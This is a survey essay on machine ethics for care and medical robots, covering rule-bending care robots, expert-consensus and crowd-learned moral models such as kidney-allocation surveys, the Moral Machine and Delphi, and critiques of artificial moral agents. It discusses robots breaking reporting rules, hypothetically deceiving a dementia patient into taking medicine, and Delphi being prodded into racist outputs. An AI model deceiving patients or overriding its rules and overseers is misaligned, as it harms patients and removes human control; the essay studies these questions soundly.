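### Robots that bend a rule

Even a well-written exception covers only situations that somebody foresaw. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) therefore let a simulated care robot break a rule when it has a good enough reason, which they call pro-social rule bending. They build on the ethical governor, a software layer that checks a robot's actions before the robot carries them out.

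Their robot has two rules. It must obey the resident, and if the resident acknowledges a reminder but does not take the medicine, it must report this to a care worker. Before making an exception to a rule, the robot finds the three most similar cases in a set judged by an eldercare practitioner with over ten years' experience, and checks whether the practitioner's opinions support the exception. It then checks the exception against its "character", three settings for how much weight it gives to the resident's autonomy, how much weight it gives to wellbeing, and how much risk it will take. A care home can adjust these settings to suit its residents.

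Ramanayake and Nallur gave the robot four different characters and six versions of the same problem. The drug's importance was low, medium or high, and the resident had missed either no doses or two. In every version, the resident kept acknowledging the reminders without taking the medicine.

When the drug was highly important, or moderately important with two doses already missed, all four robots alerted the care worker at the first opportunity. When the drug was of low importance and no doses had been missed, the robots differed from one another. The two that favoured autonomy and tolerated some risk eventually just recorded the missed dose, which broke the reporting rule. A cautious robot that favoured autonomy kept reminding the resident. The robot that put wellbeing first called the care worker after the resident twice failed to acknowledge a reminder.

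Two ethicists rated all this behaviour from 1 to 5, and 47 of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for a robot that kept asking. But Ramanayake and Nallur had told the ethicists to take each robot's character, rules and expert advice into account. One ethicist gave a 4 both to a robot that recorded the missed low-importance dose and to one that reported it. Another rating was only 3 because the ethicist expected a robot that gave such high priority to autonomy to overrule the practitioner. The ratings therefore partly measure whether a robot acted in character, and they do little to help a care home choose the right character.

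Tuning also makes it easy to build in a preference that nobody would defend openly. A care home that wanted fewer night calls could raise the priority the robot gives to autonomy, and one that feared lawsuits could raise the priority of wellbeing. The practitioner's cases limit this, since even the character that most favored autonomy called for help when the practitioner agreed with the rule. Ramanayake and Nallur describe the system as a deliberately simplified demonstration, not meant for real use.

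### How much the experts agree

The Andersons tested their claim of consensus with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, in which ethicists answer the same questions as the machine. They gave five ethicists 28 dilemmas about medicine reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 instances, about 88 per cent.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The program had already learned from 60 per cent of the questions, and one of the five ethicists was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 out of 112 answers, or about 85 per cent. All five agreed with the program on 17 of the 28 dilemmas, and a majority did on the other 11. The Andersons count a majority as a consensus. If consensus meant unanimity, their own principle would bar the machine from deciding those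 11, more than a third of the total.

The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind or accept the refusal. The Andersons reply that machines are less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and that the ethicists agreed more clearly in areas where machines are better suited to act. This reply is reasonable for a robot that only gives reminders, but a care robot cannot always separate reminding from persuading, since repeated reminders are a form of pressure.

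Hooker and Kim doubt that ethicists have better intuitions than anyone else. Their evidence is indirect because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they cite looked at whether ethicists live up to their beliefs. Ethicists who behave no better than other people may still be better at noticing morally relevant differences between cases. Deciding which experts to ask is a harder problem. In Ramanayake and Nallur's study, a care practitioner supplied the judgments and ethicists assessed the results, while the Andersons have ethicists supply the judgments as well. Even the list of duties is disputable. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed care machine may eventually have only one duty, to secure a good enough level of expected welfare.

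Hooker and Kim would test whether the reasons for an action are consistent, without relying on intuitions. Someone who lies because it is convenient must accept that everyone with the same reason may lie, and then nobody would believe the lie. This test needs no panel of experts, but somebody still has to state the reasons and work out what would happen if everyone acted on them, and experts can disagree about that too.

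Principles drawn from a small number of agreed cases carry a different risk, which is that they can fail in situations those cases leave out. Anderson and Anderson's driving rule comes from six cases, and under one of its clauses, being better at staying in lane is enough for an action to be preferred. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car could steer back. Steering back satisfies the rule by keeping the car in lane, and letting the driver swerve satisfies it by preventing harm, so the two actions tie. The Andersons accept that six cases do not cover everything and that more would refine the rule. If an ethicist added the case of the child, the program would have to correct the rule, but somebody has to think of that case before the car encounters it.

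The scores are also less reliable than the logic that uses them. In the top row of the medicine table, reminding the patient again scored 1 on autonomy. Since reminders can be a nuisance, an ethicist might reasonably score it 0. The difference on autonomy would then be −1 instead of −2, and a clear decision not to involve the overseer would become a tie. Ramanayake and Nallur's formula subtracts 0.1 from autonomy for each follow-up and a full point for physically restraining the resident, so it implausibly treats ten follow-ups as being as great a violation as holding the person down.

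The Andersons could answer that explicit numbers at least make this kind of mistake visible. When ethicists disagree, GenEth makes it clear whether they see different features, give them different degrees or rank them differently, which is harder to tell from an argument about intuitions. This helps less once the robot is in use, because the physician who enters the harm of a missed dose may be the one whose order the patient is refusing. A physician who overstates that harm settles the dispute in advance.

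Hooker and Kim also object that if violating one person's autonomy benefited ten thousand others, the Andersons would have to score the violation at −10,001 to rule it out, whereas −2 would be enough if only one person benefited. This would be a serious problem if GenEth added up its scores, but it doesn't. A clause can set a minimum for autonomy that applies however large the benefit is. The learned reminder rule lacks this protection, though, because a large enough benefit is sufficient by itself for notifying.

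The Andersons would keep machines out of cases on which experts disagree. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may be unable to stay out, since doing nothing is also a choice. One possible solution is to let the machine only advise. In *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues have developed an algorithm that advises health staff on a range of moral dilemmas. If it had no clear answer, the staff could still decide.

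A robot alone with a patient could call a person whenever the experts are divided. This is a sensible default for many tasks, and it takes only some of the staff's time. But in the medicine case, the dispute is over whether to call the doctor, so a robot that called by default would be taking a side.

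## The case for learning people's judgments and correcting them

Everyone on a ward could approve of forcing the pill on the patient and still be wrong. That possibility is the main objection to a robot that follows folk moral judgment. It has led to a third view, on which designers should learn people's judgments and then correct them. Step by step, the objection runs:

1. A robot that follows folk moral judgment does what most people around it approve of.
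2. Most people sometimes approve of things that are wrong.
3. Such a robot will therefore sometimes do wrong, however accurately it has learned what people think.
4. Designers should not accept this if they can identify people's moral mistakes and build a robot that avoids them.

It is hard to deny that majorities make moral mistakes, since whole societies have accepted slavery and denied women the vote. Someone who thinks "right" just means "approved of here" can deny it, but must then say that the first opponents of slavery were mistaken until enough people agreed with them. The last step is weaker, because designers need a way to identify mistakes that doesn't rely only on their own disagreement with the public.

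The Andersons would ask ethicists for the moral standard, while the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, the data scientist Jana Schaich Borg and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer look for it in people's own judgments, corrected for ignorance, confusion and bias.

### What people would think if they knew more

US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall applied a version of this idea to the death penalty in the 1970s. He argued that Americans knew too little about it to judge it, and would find it shocking and unjust if they knew more. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) reports that a 1976 study confirmed his hypothesis, and proposes asking what people would say about other moral issues if they were informed, rational and impartial.

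This makes idealised judgment the design target. It resembles ideal observer theory in philosophy, which holds that we are justified in thinking an act wrong if ideal observers would disapprove of it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat such disapproval only as evidence that the act is wrong, so they can accept that even ideal observers might err. They start with the public partly because it pays for public hospitals, which gives it some right to have its values represented there.

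### Fitting a model to people's choices

The team's test case is kidney transplants, where there are too few organs, so somebody has to choose between patients. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) first asked 100 people which facts about a patient a kidney policy should and should not consider. They kept the three most popular categories: age, behaviour that affects health, and general health.

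For a second survey, they turned these into three features. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That gives eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people chose who should get the kidney in each pair.

The researchers then fitted the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each kind of patient *i* a score pᵢ such that

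P(*i* chosen over *j*) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A younger patient who drank heavily and has had skin cancer has a fitted score of 0.0357, and an older patient who drank rarely and is otherwise healthy has a score of 0.0700. The model therefore predicts that a participant would choose the older patient with probability 0.0700 / (0.0357 + 0.0700), or about 66 per cent, and a system that followed the scores would do the same.

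Now suppose the hospital decides that past drinking should not count. One way to drop the feature is to give both patients the same drinking history.

| Past drinking | Younger patient's score | Older patient's score | Predicted share choosing the younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger heavy, older rare | 0.0357 | 0.0700 | 34% |
| Both rare | 0.2363 | 0.0700 | 77% |
| Both heavy | 0.0357 | 0.0113 | 76% |

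The younger patient now gets the kidney by a clear margin, whichever history the hospital assumes. The outcome changed because somebody decided which features to allow, not because anyone in the survey changed their mind.

Freedman and colleagues' program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, and uses the scores only to choose between solutions that reach that number. In simulations, it found kidneys for the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as for the lowest-scoring ones. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the results hardly changed. This is reassuring, because a score reflects how often people choose a patient, and being chosen four times as often does not make someone's life four times as important. The exact numbers matter much more in Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner.

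With more features, researchers can no longer ask about every combination, so they often assume that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, but many people don't think this way. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney decisions for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules, four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six were unsure of some of their judgments.

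The wrong kind of model can remain inaccurate however well researchers choose their questions. In simulations for *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), Keswani and colleagues fitted linear models to choices generated by a decision tree, and the errors remained fairly high. Somebody who thinks that no benefit could justify forcing a pill on a competent patient has a similar rule, and a model that adds up points would break it if the benefit were large enough. Even a suitable model has to be fitted to inconsistent answers. In Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues' *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), people changed their responses to controversial kidney-allocation cases about 10 to 18 per cent of the time.

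### Removing ignorance, confusion and bias

A fitted model predicts the judgments people actually make. To predict how they would judge if they knew the relevant facts, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest giving participants different amounts of information and measuring how their judgments change. In the ward example, researchers could tell only some participants that the drug is useful but not indispensable. If those participants approve of force less often, the model can adjust everyone else's judgments by the same amount.

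Confusion is harder to measure. Researchers could describe each patient by three, six or nine features and see whether a participant gives one feature great weight only when there are nine. If so, the extra detail may have confused the participant, but the feature may also matter more in that context. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

To reduce bias, the researchers would first leave out features that people think should not count. In their preliminary surveys, the vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not influence who gets a kidney. But race can still influence a model that leaves it out, because a postcode can carry much of the same information. So the researchers would compare how often otherwise similar black and white patients receive a kidney, and correct for any gap. To make that comparison, somebody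 has to keep the racial data that the model may not use in its decisions.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call these suggestions rough and have not tested all of them. Testing them fully may be impossible because nobody has observed the choices of a fully informed and impartial person. Researchers can, however, check a model of people's actual judgments against choices that were not used to build it. They can also test smaller corrections, for example by checking whether people who receive a missing fact change their minds as the model predicted.

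The intended user is someone like the surgeon Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe, who is woken at three in the morning and has a few minutes to decide which patient gets a kidney. An AI trained on the surgeon's earlier judgments would predict what the surgeon would decide if rested, informed and unbiased. If the prediction differed from the surgeon's current judgment, the surgeon would have a reason to reconsider but would still make the decision. Most of the public seems to want this arrangement, though the sample is small. In the 2025 interviews, 17 of 20 people favoured cautious use of AI with significant human oversight. A robot that acted on the prediction by itself would have no second opinion, so the case for using corrected judgments as advice is considerably stronger than the case for letting a robot act on them.

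### The Moral Machine and voting by model

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) gathered a far larger set of moral choices through a website, with 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident and chose which of two groups it should kill. The accidents differed in nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally.

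Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, meaning that visitors spared the young in roughly three choices in four. Visitors also preferred, less strongly, to spare executives over homeless people. Those from countries with greater economic inequality treated high- and low-status characters more unequally. A car that faithfully copied these answers would copy a prejudice about whose life is worth more, as the objection predicts.

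Awad and colleagues do not claim that policy should follow the results. They note that Germany's 2017 ethical rules for automated driving forbid distinctions based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with the preference for sparing the young. They think policymakers may overrule the public on this, but would have to explain why and would face a backlash when a car killed a child. The sample is self-selected, and the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than elsewhere.

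*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a decision-making system built from 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to the same website. The system learns a model of each voter's preferences, combines these into one summary model and, when a dilemma arises, uses the summary to work out how the voters would vote on the options. The researchers argue that a machine can make ethical decisions this way even if nobody agrees on the principles.

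In the summary model, each option *x* has an average appeal μ(*x*), which depends on its features. Individual voters vary around this average, and the probability that a voter prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the option with the highest μ is then an acceptable winner under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. Designers therefore don't have to choose between the many rules that meet these conditions. The convenience comes from the model, which excludes in advance the voting cycles that real groups can produce. Strategic voting is a further problem, and *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which extends the method, leaves it for future research.

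Conitzer and others have argued that combining many people's views could produce a system morally better than any one person, because individual mistakes would cancel out. But mistakes cancel out only if people don't share them. Suppose each person's judgment is the right answer, plus an error *b* that everybody makes, plus a random error of their own. In an average over *n* people, the random part shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. With 1.3 million voters, it is less than a thousandth of its size for one voter, but *b* is unchanged, so even a huge survey would reproduce a common prejudice almost exactly.

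Noothigattu and colleagues would hold the vote only if every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law had not settled it. The refused-medicine case might never reach a vote, because calling the doctor could avoid the dilemma and the law on compulsory treatment may already determine whether anyone may use force.

### Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, could judge actions without needing a list of features. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presented it as a language model that had learned from crowd workers' moral verdicts and could judge any action a user typed in. It could take some account of context. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi called ignoring a phone call from one's boss "bad", even on workdays, but accepted it during a meeting.

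Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how visitors soon got Delphi to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and how the website added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* adds that Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" and becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Its developers acknowledged that it struggled with actions that might be illegal, such as running a red light when in a hurry.

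Kilov and colleagues argued that predicting people's verdicts is different from reasoning well about morality, so agreement with people in 90 per cent of cases does not answer these criticisms. The odd verdicts are also hard to repair. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg object that a system which learns from raw text, without human categories, may predict that people will condemn an act but cannot give reasons that people would recognise. If the kidney model favours the wrong patient, by contrast, a critic can see that drinking made the difference and argue about whether it should.

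The latest published account is Jiang, Hwang and colleagues' *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2025). It starts from the fact that millions of people already rely on chatbots and other AI systems for help with decisions. This is a good reason to study what such systems learn about morality, since people would have asked other systems for advice even without Delphi. Jiang and colleagues also let others request the training data, which they call the Commonsense Norm Bank, so critics can check the verdicts for prejudice.

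### Who decides what counts as a bias

Correcting people's judgments requires deciding which influences are errors, and that is often a moral decision. In the example above, past drinking determined who got the kidney. Some people think it is fair to hold heavy drinking against a patient, while others consider this prejudice against people with an addiction, and no statistical test can show who is right.

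The refused medicine raises the same problem. Many people think it worse to harm someone by acting than to allow an equal harm by doing nothing. Psychologists often call this omission bias, and a utilitarian would want to correct it, but on a duty-based view it may be a sound moral distinction. *OMIT the Action* (2026), a paper on measuring this bias, refers to the philosophical disagreement in its full title. The public is more reluctant to use force on a patient than to let the patient miss a dose. If designers "corrected" that reluctance, the robot would be more willing to force the pill on the patient. People may also give a refusal less weight because the patient is in compulsory treatment, which could be a reasonable response to doubts about the patient's competence or a prejudice against such patients.

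Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that correcting people's moral judgments for ignorance, confusion and bias holds people to standards they already accept, rather than imposing one from outside. Most people admit that moral judgments should not rest on these faults, and they criticise their opponents for them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare this with language, where a speaker who makes a slip of the tongue still knows the grammar.

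Correcting learned judgments works well where people agree on a standard but fail to meet it. Someone who sincerely thinks race is irrelevant, but favours patients of one race, has no grounds to object if a model removes that influence. Correction can even remove some prejudices that people openly defend, because these often rest on false beliefs about the people concerned that better information would undermine. But it does not help with drinking or omissions, where informed people disagree about the standard itself.

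The answer also fails if a community knows the facts and still thinks a prejudice is justified. Freedman and colleagues considered a category only if more participants thought it should count than thought it should not. If most people in a society believed that race should count, the same procedure could put race into the model. The original objection then applies to the survey of features, because a majority can be wrong about what is relevant as easily as about what to do. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would add features that ethicists have proposed, but would then ask the public to approve the revised list.

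The philosopher Julian Savulescu and his colleagues propose an approach better suited to this problem: weigh public attitudes against ethical theories and look for a policy that fits both reasonably well. Public attitudes count for more where the theories leave room for reasonable disagreement. A preference for executives over homeless people would carry little weight because hardly any theory supports it, but the public might have a real say on whether a car should spare the young. In the refused-medicine case, public approval of force would probably not be enough to justify it, since utilitarian and duty-based views could both oppose it.

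Someone still has to weigh the values, and Savulescu doesn't assign that role to a machine. In *How to Use AI Ethically for Ethical Decision-Making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) welcome algorithms like that of Meier and colleagues as aids to human decisions, because such algorithms make explicit which values are involved and how much weight each receives. A hospital could use such a tool to show staff and patients how much their views had counted and where theory had overridden them. People who rejected the chosen theories would still object, but they would know which weights to dispute.

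## The case against giving robots moral decisions

A robot could take its moral standard from local norms, from experts or from corrected public opinion, but all three plans assume that robots should make moral decisions. The technology ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, think nobody has justified that assumption. They use "artificial moral agents" to mean robots that reason about ethics without human input at the time, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security. They examine seven reasons for building such robots and reject all of them. They accept that robots will work in hospitals and care homes, but want people to make the moral decisions there.

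### Making a robot safe without making it moral

Scheutz has argued that the only way to minimise harm is to build robots that detect and resolve moral situations as people do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that lawn mowers and lift doors can hurt people too, and engineers made them safer with guards and sensors, not moral reasoning. People also limit where they use dangerous machines, for example by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. If the aim is to prevent harm, a hospital needs a safe robot, and calling it moral only encourages patients to believe that it cares about them. Scheutz's argument is also too broad, because it would require even a fridge to be a moral agent if it could harm its owner by leaking personal data.

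A machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role in it. This is an objection to other machine ethicists' claim that moral machines are inevitable because robots are entering hospitals, care homes and armies. A therapy dog in a care home needs to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, uses a caller's breathing and speech to estimate the risk of a heart attack. Lives may depend on the estimate, but the operator still decides what to do. Similarly, a ward robot could bring medicine and report that the patient had refused it, and a nurse could decide what to do next.

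Some engineers want moral competence in robots because they cannot predict what a complex machine will do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict the machine's surroundings. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could not predict its next move, but this was harmless because the program could only play Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also think the argument from unpredictability is hard to reconcile with the claim that moral robots would win public trust, since people have little reason to trust a machine that nobody can predict. The public could instead trust designers who follow a code of conduct, or a development process that meets a certified standard.

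A moral robot might refuse to help somebody do wrong, but its designers would have to know what it should refuse. A car that will not start when the driver has been drinking could trap a woman trying to escape a violent partner. An old person at home might ask a robot for a fourth glass of wine, and it is unclear whether the robot should fetch it.

The remaining two reasons are that robots could be better moral reasoners than people, because they are consistent and never tired, and that building them would teach us about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply to the first that "better" requires a standard of moral truth and a way of knowing it. That requirement is too strict, because we can see without a theory of moral truth that a robot that never hits a resident is better in that respect than a carer who sometimes does. They reply to the second that ethical theories have little to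 do with how people reason, so programming a theory into a machine reveals little about human morality.

They conclude that governments should suspend sales of robots said to have ethical reasoning skills, while academics continue to study them. Fossa, Neely and other machine ethicists (2019) replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. These ethicists do not all accept the reasons under attack, but they agree that studying such machines scientifically has considerable value. The proposed moratorium would stop only sales, so it is compatible with that view.

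### Answering for a decision and understanding it

The philosopher Robert Sparrow would deny that a robot was moral even if it always did what a good nurse would do. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he says he thinks the attempt to build ethics into machines rests on a mistaken idea of what ethics is. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he regards ethics as more personal than machine ethicists usually assume. In the case of the refused medicine, a nurse who holds the patient down may have to face that patient the next morning and may regret it for years, while a robot can produce an apology without regretting anything.

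A functionalist would reply that anything that acts like a moral agent is one. On this view, a robot qualifies if it responds to moral reasons, limits harm and changes its behaviour after criticism. *Moral zombies* counters that engineers may never build a machine that fully matches people in these ways. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* goes further, arguing that virtue requires acting for the right reasons, which a machine without experience cannot do, however well it behaves. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* challenges the common view that robots cannot be responsible in the way human adults are.

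For the patient, it may matter more that somebody can explain what happened, put it right and prevent it from happening again. A hospital can do this even if the robot understands nothing. The argument from responsibility therefore shows only that people must take responsibility for a robot's decisions, not that the robot must make none. But Asaro warns in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* that if we treat robots as moral agents too early, people may escape responsibility for what they do through them. For example, a hospital that had told its robot to enforce every order could blame the robot's judgment when a patient complained.

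In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2020) argues from what robots can do, finding that those described as ethical, or minimally ethical, worked only in quite constrained settings. She sees some value in trying to improve them but thinks it is more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence and social understanding. Her evidence is now dated, because an LLM can discuss almost any situation on a ward, but her conclusion has held up better because a robot also has to understand what is happening in the room.

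### What carers could lose

The philosopher Shannon Vallor is concerned about the people whose work a robot takes over. She sees caring as a way people develop the skills it requires and become empathic, according to *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015). A nurse presumably learns to tell a frightened refusal from a considered one by dealing with many refusals. If a robot handles all the routine ones, the nurse will have had less practice when a difficult one comes.

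This is plausible, but how much skill carers would lose is an empirical question. Tests of moral sensitivity like the one for dental students could show whether nurses become worse at noticing moral issues after robots take over part of their work. Robots might also give carers more opportunity to practise the skills that Vallor values. A carer exhausted from lifting and fetching may have little patience left for a frightened resident, and a robot could do some of the lifting.

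### Designing around the point of an activity

Van Wynsberghe's alternative to moral machines is care-centred value sensitive design, which adapts a method from computing that treats moral and social values as design requirements from the start. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* explains that she draws on Joan Tronto, a care ethicist who divides care into four stages, each with a guiding value. Caring about someone takes attentiveness, caring for them takes responsibility, giving care takes competence, and receiving it involves responsiveness. Designers study the setting, the care practice, the people involved and the type of robot, and ask how the robot would affect those values. For example, a nurse draws the curtain before washing a patient in bed to protect the patient's privacy and dignity, and a robot that washed patients efficiently but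 in full view would protect neither.

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe add a test based on the nature of the activity. A goal-directed activity, such as surgery or an ordinary car journey, is done for a result outside the activity itself, while a practice-oriented activity, such as reading a novel or spending an evening with friends, is done largely for its own sake. Most care is both, so they describe care in finer detail to look for parts that a robot could take over. They think it is permissible to give a robot the goal-directed part if people keep doing the rest.

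Nurses who collect urine from children in chemotherapy need the sample to test for toxins, which can pass through the skin, and they often have no time to put on protective clothing. Van Wynsberghe proposes a robot that removes this danger by collecting the sample for them. It travels to the room by itself but waits for the nurse to confirm that he or she is there, so the child still sees a person. It takes the sample from the toilet or waste bin, never from the child's body, and returns to the nurse. The nurse then decides whether the robot should carry the sample to the laboratory or do the analysis itself, and remains responsible for getting the result to the oncologist.

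Lifting an old person out of bed is harder to divide. The physical task is to raise the person at a safe angle, speed and force, and lower them into a wheelchair. But the carer also makes eye contact, checks the person's physical and neurological condition, and earns their trust. That trust matters later, when the person has to be honest about symptoms or take a medicine.

Two residents could reasonably disagree about whether a robot should lift them. One may see lifting as simply a way to get to the wheelchair, and prefer a machine she controls to a sympathetic helper. Another may value the human contact and refuse the machine, even if it is safer. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe think this disagreement may be impossible to resolve because both views of lifting are legitimate, so they think the old people themselves should choose.

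They accept limits on this choice. A nursing home has many residents and complex procedures, so it cannot grant every preference. A robot should also refuse to lower somebody over a high balcony, even if a mentally competent person asks it to, but so should a human helper. Money could be a more serious obstacle. Once a home has bought lifting machines, it may stop employing enough people to lift the residents who want a human. Many people might want one. *The Increasing Centrality of Robotic Technology in the Context of Nursing Care* (Gibelli, Ricci and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2014 survey of 27 European countries in which more than half of respondents strongly opposed receiving care from robots.

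For the refused medicine, the test would probably let a robot carry the pills and leave a nurse to find out why the patient doesn't want them. This division of labour is sensible, but the test covers only one activity at a time. A care home could hand over meals, lifting, samples and reminders to robots, each for a good reason, until its staff rarely needed to enter a resident's room. The design method also has little practical record. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* reports that its authors knew of no empirical study that had followed it.

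### What writers on eldercare robots worry about

The wider literature on eldercare robots is large and rather speculative. For *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) screened 1,518 publications and included 248. They identified at least 60 broad ethical aspects and sorted them into opportunities, hazards and unsettled questions. They considered only social robots, which keep people company or help them stay in touch with others, and they searched in early 2023, so the review offers little evidence about robots built on recent LLMs.

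Writers often cite the same feature for and against robots. A companion robot may reduce loneliness during a pandemic, but it may also give relatives an excuse to visit less. Monitoring may let somebody stay at home for longer but invade their privacy. A robot that treats everybody alike could avoid a carer's prejudices, but one that looks like a toy could make an old person feel like a child. Writers mostly treat deception as a hazard, especially for people with dementia, who may take a robot for a living thing, though some of the benefits may depend on deception. They discuss moral deskilling less often. Unsettled questions include whether robots should have any autonomy and when one may act without consent to protect somebody.

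Leineweber and colleagues find that much of this debate consists of hopes and fears about the future, and that claims about quality of life lack sufficient evidence. Some arguments are confused. Writers often claim that social robots would give staff more time to talk to residents, although talking to residents is what these robots are for. Their examples of work the robots could take over tend to be jobs like disinfecting door handles, which a simpler machine could do.

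Many disputes also depend on an unstated idea of good care. Someone who thinks good care requires a human relationship will reject a robot that would be acceptable to someone who cares only whether the task gets done. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe's test at least makes this disagreement explicit. Leineweber and colleagues did not assess the quality of the arguments, and after the first 100 publications they coded mainly new points. Their total of 60 therefore reflects the breadth of the debate, not how many writers share a concern or how well they support it.

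### Formosa and Ryan's reply

The philosopher Paul Formosa and the computer scientist Malcolm Ryan agree that a toaster needs no ethics. But a robot in a care home will meet moral situations whether or not anybody built it for them, and Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, argue that safety is sometimes not enough to deal with these. They describe three kinds of case:

- **Failing to help.** A safe robot will not push anybody into a river, but it will not try to rescue somebody who falls in either.
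- **Choosing between people.** A robotic triage nurse with too little medicine for everyone has to decide whose safety comes first, and making the robot safer does not produce more medicine.
- **Safety against other values.** A robot designed only for safety might try to make sure that a patient always takes a medicine, and so ignore the patient's right to refuse it.

They would let a robot make moral decisions in such cases only if handing the decision to a human is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

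Formosa and Ryan also answer the other objections. The car that traps a woman fleeing violence follows a fixed rule, so the example is hardly an argument against machines that can consider the circumstances. They think the robot should usually fetch the fourth glass of wine, as a relative usually would, because people are entitled to make unhealthy choices. People also disagree about ethics and still have to make moral decisions. Building moral machines can teach us about ethics too, since the Andersons say their program MedEthEx found a principle in experts' judgments that nobody had stated before.

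They compare a robot's owner to a dog's owner, who can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it. They take deskilling seriously, particularly in care work, but think people would still practise their moral skills with one another, and that it would be perverse to keep making worse decisions just for the practice. This is convincing for a single decision but less so for a whole profession, because somebody has to be skilled enough to notice when the robot is wrong. They concede that moral competence could reduce trust, for instance if a robot deceived a patient with dementia into taking medicine for her own good.

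### Whether restricting the robot's tasks is enough

Robbins has developed the idea of restricting a machine's surroundings, which he calls envelopment. A dishwasher works inside a box, so it can't hit anyone with a plate, as a humanoid robot at a sink might. Formosa and Ryan say that enveloping an AI system requires knowing its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. They object that self-driving cars would need separate zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. People everywhere else would still have to rely on human drivers, who may be more dangerous, and a self-driving car could still break down in front of another inside a zone.

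On a staffed ward, restriction works much better. Suppose a robot can carry medicine and report refusals but cannot use force. In a home where 60 residents each take medicine three times a day and refuse one dose in 20, it would report nine refusals a day. At five minutes each, these would take a nurse 45 minutes. That seems manageable, and the drug in the refused-medicine case is not indispensable, so a short delay should do little harm. By Formosa and Ryan's condition, the robot should then leave the decision to a person. The refused medicine is therefore a weaker example for their case than it seems, at least where a nurse is nearby.

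A rule to report every refusal still has moral consequences, because some patients would rather keep a refusal private. Asaro similarly argues that a hospital's choice of who gets the last dose of a life-saving drug has moral weight, whether the hospital rolls dice, follows a principle or asks a robot. But with a fixed rule, the hospital has made the choice in advance, and patients can find out what the rule is and complain about it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept this, since they object to robots, not people, making moral decisions.

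Restriction is harder to defend in a private home at night. If a resident falls and the robot cannot reach anybody, a machine that only carries medicine will leave her on the floor. Designers could add a rule to call an ambulance, which would cover most falls. But she might tell the robot not to call. A fixed rule would either override every refusal or accept every one, including one from somebody confused after hitting her head. Formosa and Ryan's case is much stronger here, because a resident could die while the robot waits for a human decision.

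Even on a well-staffed ward, a companion robot could hardly meet Robbins's conditions, because nobody can list everything that residents will say to it or everything that an LLM will answer. Suppose a resident confides that she hides her tablets because they make her dizzy, and asks the robot to keep it secret. The home could allow only scripted replies, but it would lose most of the companionship it bought the robot for. It could instead tell residents beforehand that the robot passes on anything they say about medicines. A person would then have made the moral decision, but the robot would still have to recognise that a remark about dizziness was also about refusing treatment.

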